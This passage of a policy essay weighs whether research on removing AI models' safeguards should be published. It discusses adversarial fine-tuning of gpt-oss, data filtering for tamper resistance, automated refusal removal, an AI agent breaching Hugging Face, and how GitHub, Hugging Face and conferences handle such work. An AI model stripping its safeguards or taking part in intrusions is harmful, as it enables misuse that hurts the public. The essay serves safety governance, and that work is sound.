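The study compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The altered model did worse than o3 on nearly every biology test and was at most slightly better than the open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model stayed below the threshold.

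OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that answer. But the published comparison at least lets outsiders see its reasoning, including a weakness that works against OpenAI's case for release. The team did not train the rival models to be dangerous, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could be and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

Research on removing safeguards also helps people build tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards survive attempts to remove them. Developers had proposed several methods, but other researchers kept defeating them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each a small update to the model's weights). Without published attacks, developers might have relied on those methods.

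*Deep Ignorance* tried a different approach: keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents on certain biology topics, about 8 percent of the main training text under the stricter filter. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific writing. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning them on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, so a business adapting such a model would be unlikely to weaken this protection by accident.

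The method has several limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no defense the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for the information themselves may not gain much from a model that relays it. The tests used harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real biological danger. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, far less effort than OpenAI's imagined adversary could make.

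Filtering may also suit biology better than computer security. A developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model must learn how software fails in order to write and repair it. Partial filtering may not work even in biology. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared it with a similar model trained without that reduction.

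Some defenders want finished models as well as papers. After an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face advised other organizations to keep a capable model ready on their own computers. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), one reason was to avoid "guardrail lockout", in which a hosted model refuses to help defenders respond to an ongoing attack. Hugging Face's business is distributing such models, but the problem is real, and an open-weight model with its safeguards intact might refuse too.

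### The case against

The objection to publishing is that it permanently turns a skilled job into an easy one. The most common way of removing refusals is an example. According to Stokel-Walker, a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues helped establish its scientific basis. The free tool that appeared in late 2025 then automated the job. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the results.

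The 2024 paper argued that it changed the risk little, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. That was a fair judgment of the paper by itself, but the same argument applies to almost every paper. The first shows that removal is possible, the next makes it cheaper, and a programmer packages the result, each adding only a little to what was already public. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models has the same problem. If each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, the danger can rise greatly without anyone deciding to allow it.

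A limit based on absolute danger would avoid this. OpenAI used both the comparison and an absolute limit, its "High" threshold. Researchers who publish on removing safeguards could also consider how capable models are likely to be in a year or two, since their methods may work on those models too.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that mistakes with open weights are more serious because a release is permanent. A published method for removing safeguards lasts just as long, but it becomes less useful if developers find safeguards that resist it, while a capable modified model keeps all its abilities. This is a good reason to treat papers more leniently than modified models.

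### The H5N1 papers

Biologists faced a comparable decision in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists with a good reason to see those details would get them separately.

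No one found a workable way to arrange that. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the board reversed itself after considering revised versions, which made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

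*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the controversy as a precedent for restricting the spread of dangerous research. The precedent is weak, since the restriction lasted about six months and ended in full publication. But it does show that scientists and journals will accept a delay without a court order, and that anyone who proposes to share details only with vetted researchers should set up a system for doing so before the paper is ready.

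Research on removing AI safeguards is easier to misuse than the flu papers were. Misusing those papers would also have required virus samples, a laboratory and considerable skill, while removing a model's refusals takes little more than a published method and a rented computer. But the flu papers described something new, and most papers on safeguard removal improve on methods that are already public.

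US policy on dangerous biology has since concentrated on funding. The government paused funding for certain experiments in 2014, introduced a review process for them in 2017, and published a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, a deadline they missed. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

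Funding rules apply before an experiment takes place, when it can still be prevented. They would cover university laboratories that use federal grants to study safeguard removal, but not hobbyists, who don't need a grant to do it.

### GitHub

GitHub's current rule grew out of a dispute in March 2021. A researcher posted code that exploited ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, while Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using the flaws to break into servers around the world. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the code down under its acceptable-use policies. The removal drew widespread criticism (The Hacker News, 2021). GitHub then proposed a clearer policy, took public comments for a month, and adopted the result in June (GitHub, *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, 2021).

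GitHub's policy now allows code with both good and bad uses, and GitHub says it will "assume positive intention" from people who post it. It may restrict such code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver it. It usually does this by requiring users to log in, and removes the code only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and the owner can appeal. GitHub also recommends, but does not require, that people label potentially harmful research code and give a contact address for complaints.

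This rule makes sense for attack code, which usually becomes less dangerous as people install the fix. It almost certainly allows software that removes a model's refusals to stay on GitHub, because running the software attacks nobody and any later misuse of the model happens elsewhere. The rule also doesn't account for harm that grows as models improve. GitHub could address this by asking authors to hold back automated tools for new removal methods for a few months, but it expressly states in the policy that it does not aim to remove dual-use content permanently.

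### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's written policy is stricter. It bars content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, which quotes a version captured in May 2026. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to minimize the risk that it could produce sexual material involving children or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can delete content and close accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

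Read literally, the clause on malicious code might cover any good programming model, since most will write something harmful if a user words the request well. In practice, Hugging Face seems to look at how an uploader describes a model. In October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker reported no explanation for why similarly described versions stayed online. Uploaders can easily evade a rule that depends on marketing by changing the description without changing the weights.

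The company's approach to sexual images has been similarly inconsistent. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3 percent of the tools examined had any moderation. After a journalist sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

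Part of the explanation may be that Hugging Face prefers persuasion. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it would encourage users and model owners to resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". That can work when both sides want to stay on the site, but it offers little to someone harmed by a model who has never heard of Hugging Face.

Even consistent enforcement would have limits. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, its users organized to save them. More than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Removing modified models from the largest site would still make them harder for casual users to find, and would take away the free storage and bandwidth that very large files need. Deleting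 a model within hours of its upload would do more good than deleting it months later, since fewer people would have a copy to repost.

### arXiv and the conferences

arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, checks mainly that a submission is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards. It does not appear to have a specific rule against papers that explain how to remove safeguards. An author who regrets posting one can mark it as withdrawn, but earlier versions remain available.

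The large machine-learning conferences ask authors to consider misuse but seldom forbid anything. NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, and reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. ICML requires a statement on the paper's wider impact, but its template has offered a stock sentence for authors who think nothing needs highlighting. ICLR encourages an ethics statement. These policies have not kept out research on safeguard removal. ICLR accepted the 2023 paper on fine-tuning by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, and NeurIPS accepted the paper by Arditi and colleagues.

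Security conferences put more weight on sharing. USENIX Security asks authors to discuss ethics and expects them to release their code and data or explain why they cannot. An AI researcher may therefore have to justify releasing a tool when submitting to one conference and withholding it when submitting to another.

Asking for statements does not seem to change much. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking. Thirty-one acknowledged that their work could be misused, but only eight took a specific countermeasure, such as reporting the flaws they found or restricting access. Half of the papers released their code or prompts. These papers were more likely than the rest to acknowledge possible misuse (70 percent compared with 44 percent) but no more likely to take specific precautions.

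Conference reviewers also often read a paper months after it was posted to arXiv, so rejecting it would punish the author without keeping the method from anyone. Funders and university departments could ask the same questions before the work begins, when the answers might still change it.

### Publishing less than everything

Researchers can publish the result of a dangerous experiment without publishing everything needed to repeat it, most simply by withholding the code. This makes the result much harder to check, because scientists who rewrite the program and get a different result cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong or they made a mistake. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36 percent of the peer-reviewed papers it sampled on the security of language technology came without usable public code. It warns that attackers may benefit while defenders are still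 rebuilding the method. Withholding code is justified only for a genuinely new method, since withholding it for a variation on a method that a free tool already automates protects almost nobody and makes reviewers' work harder.

Delaying publication of a result does less harm than withholding it permanently, since other scientists can eventually check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that authors register what they are withholding and why, then release it once the risk falls or a countermeasure exists. Registration lets readers see that something is missing. But the risk from an open-weight model may never fall, so authors should also set a date to reconsider. Long delays are also a problem in AI because the model studied may be obsolete by the time anyone can test the result.

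The same proposal would let authors share weights, prompts or test records with vetted researchers who agree to keep them private. Those researchers could then check the results, but others could not. This kind of restricted sharing can work on a modest scale. For example, *Deep Ignorance* attacked its filtered models using text from another team's collection, which researchers have to apply to download.

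Independent researchers who search for software flaws and sell their findings had no access to Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the participating companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved to other companies' products, which may have benefited. But if a similar program controlled access to modified models, researchers at small or foreign universities could be unable to check the most important safety claims. An independent body with published criteria would be a better gatekeeper than the company whose model is being tested.

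The last option is to publish measurements and describe the method only in outline. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and did not release the altered weights. This approach protects the method well, but readers have to trust that the team tried hard. A developer could make a feeble attempt to alter its own model and report reassuring numbers, and nobody could prove that the attempt was feeble.

Outside testers can reduce this problem. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on additional tests of the altered gpt-oss. On average, the model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading Chinese open-weight model with web access. Authors can also report how much they spent and what kinds of data they used, which helps readers judge the strength of an attack but reveals little about how to carry it out. If the model is open-weight, others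 can download the same file and try the attack themselves, so they can challenge a study's main claim even if it gives few details.
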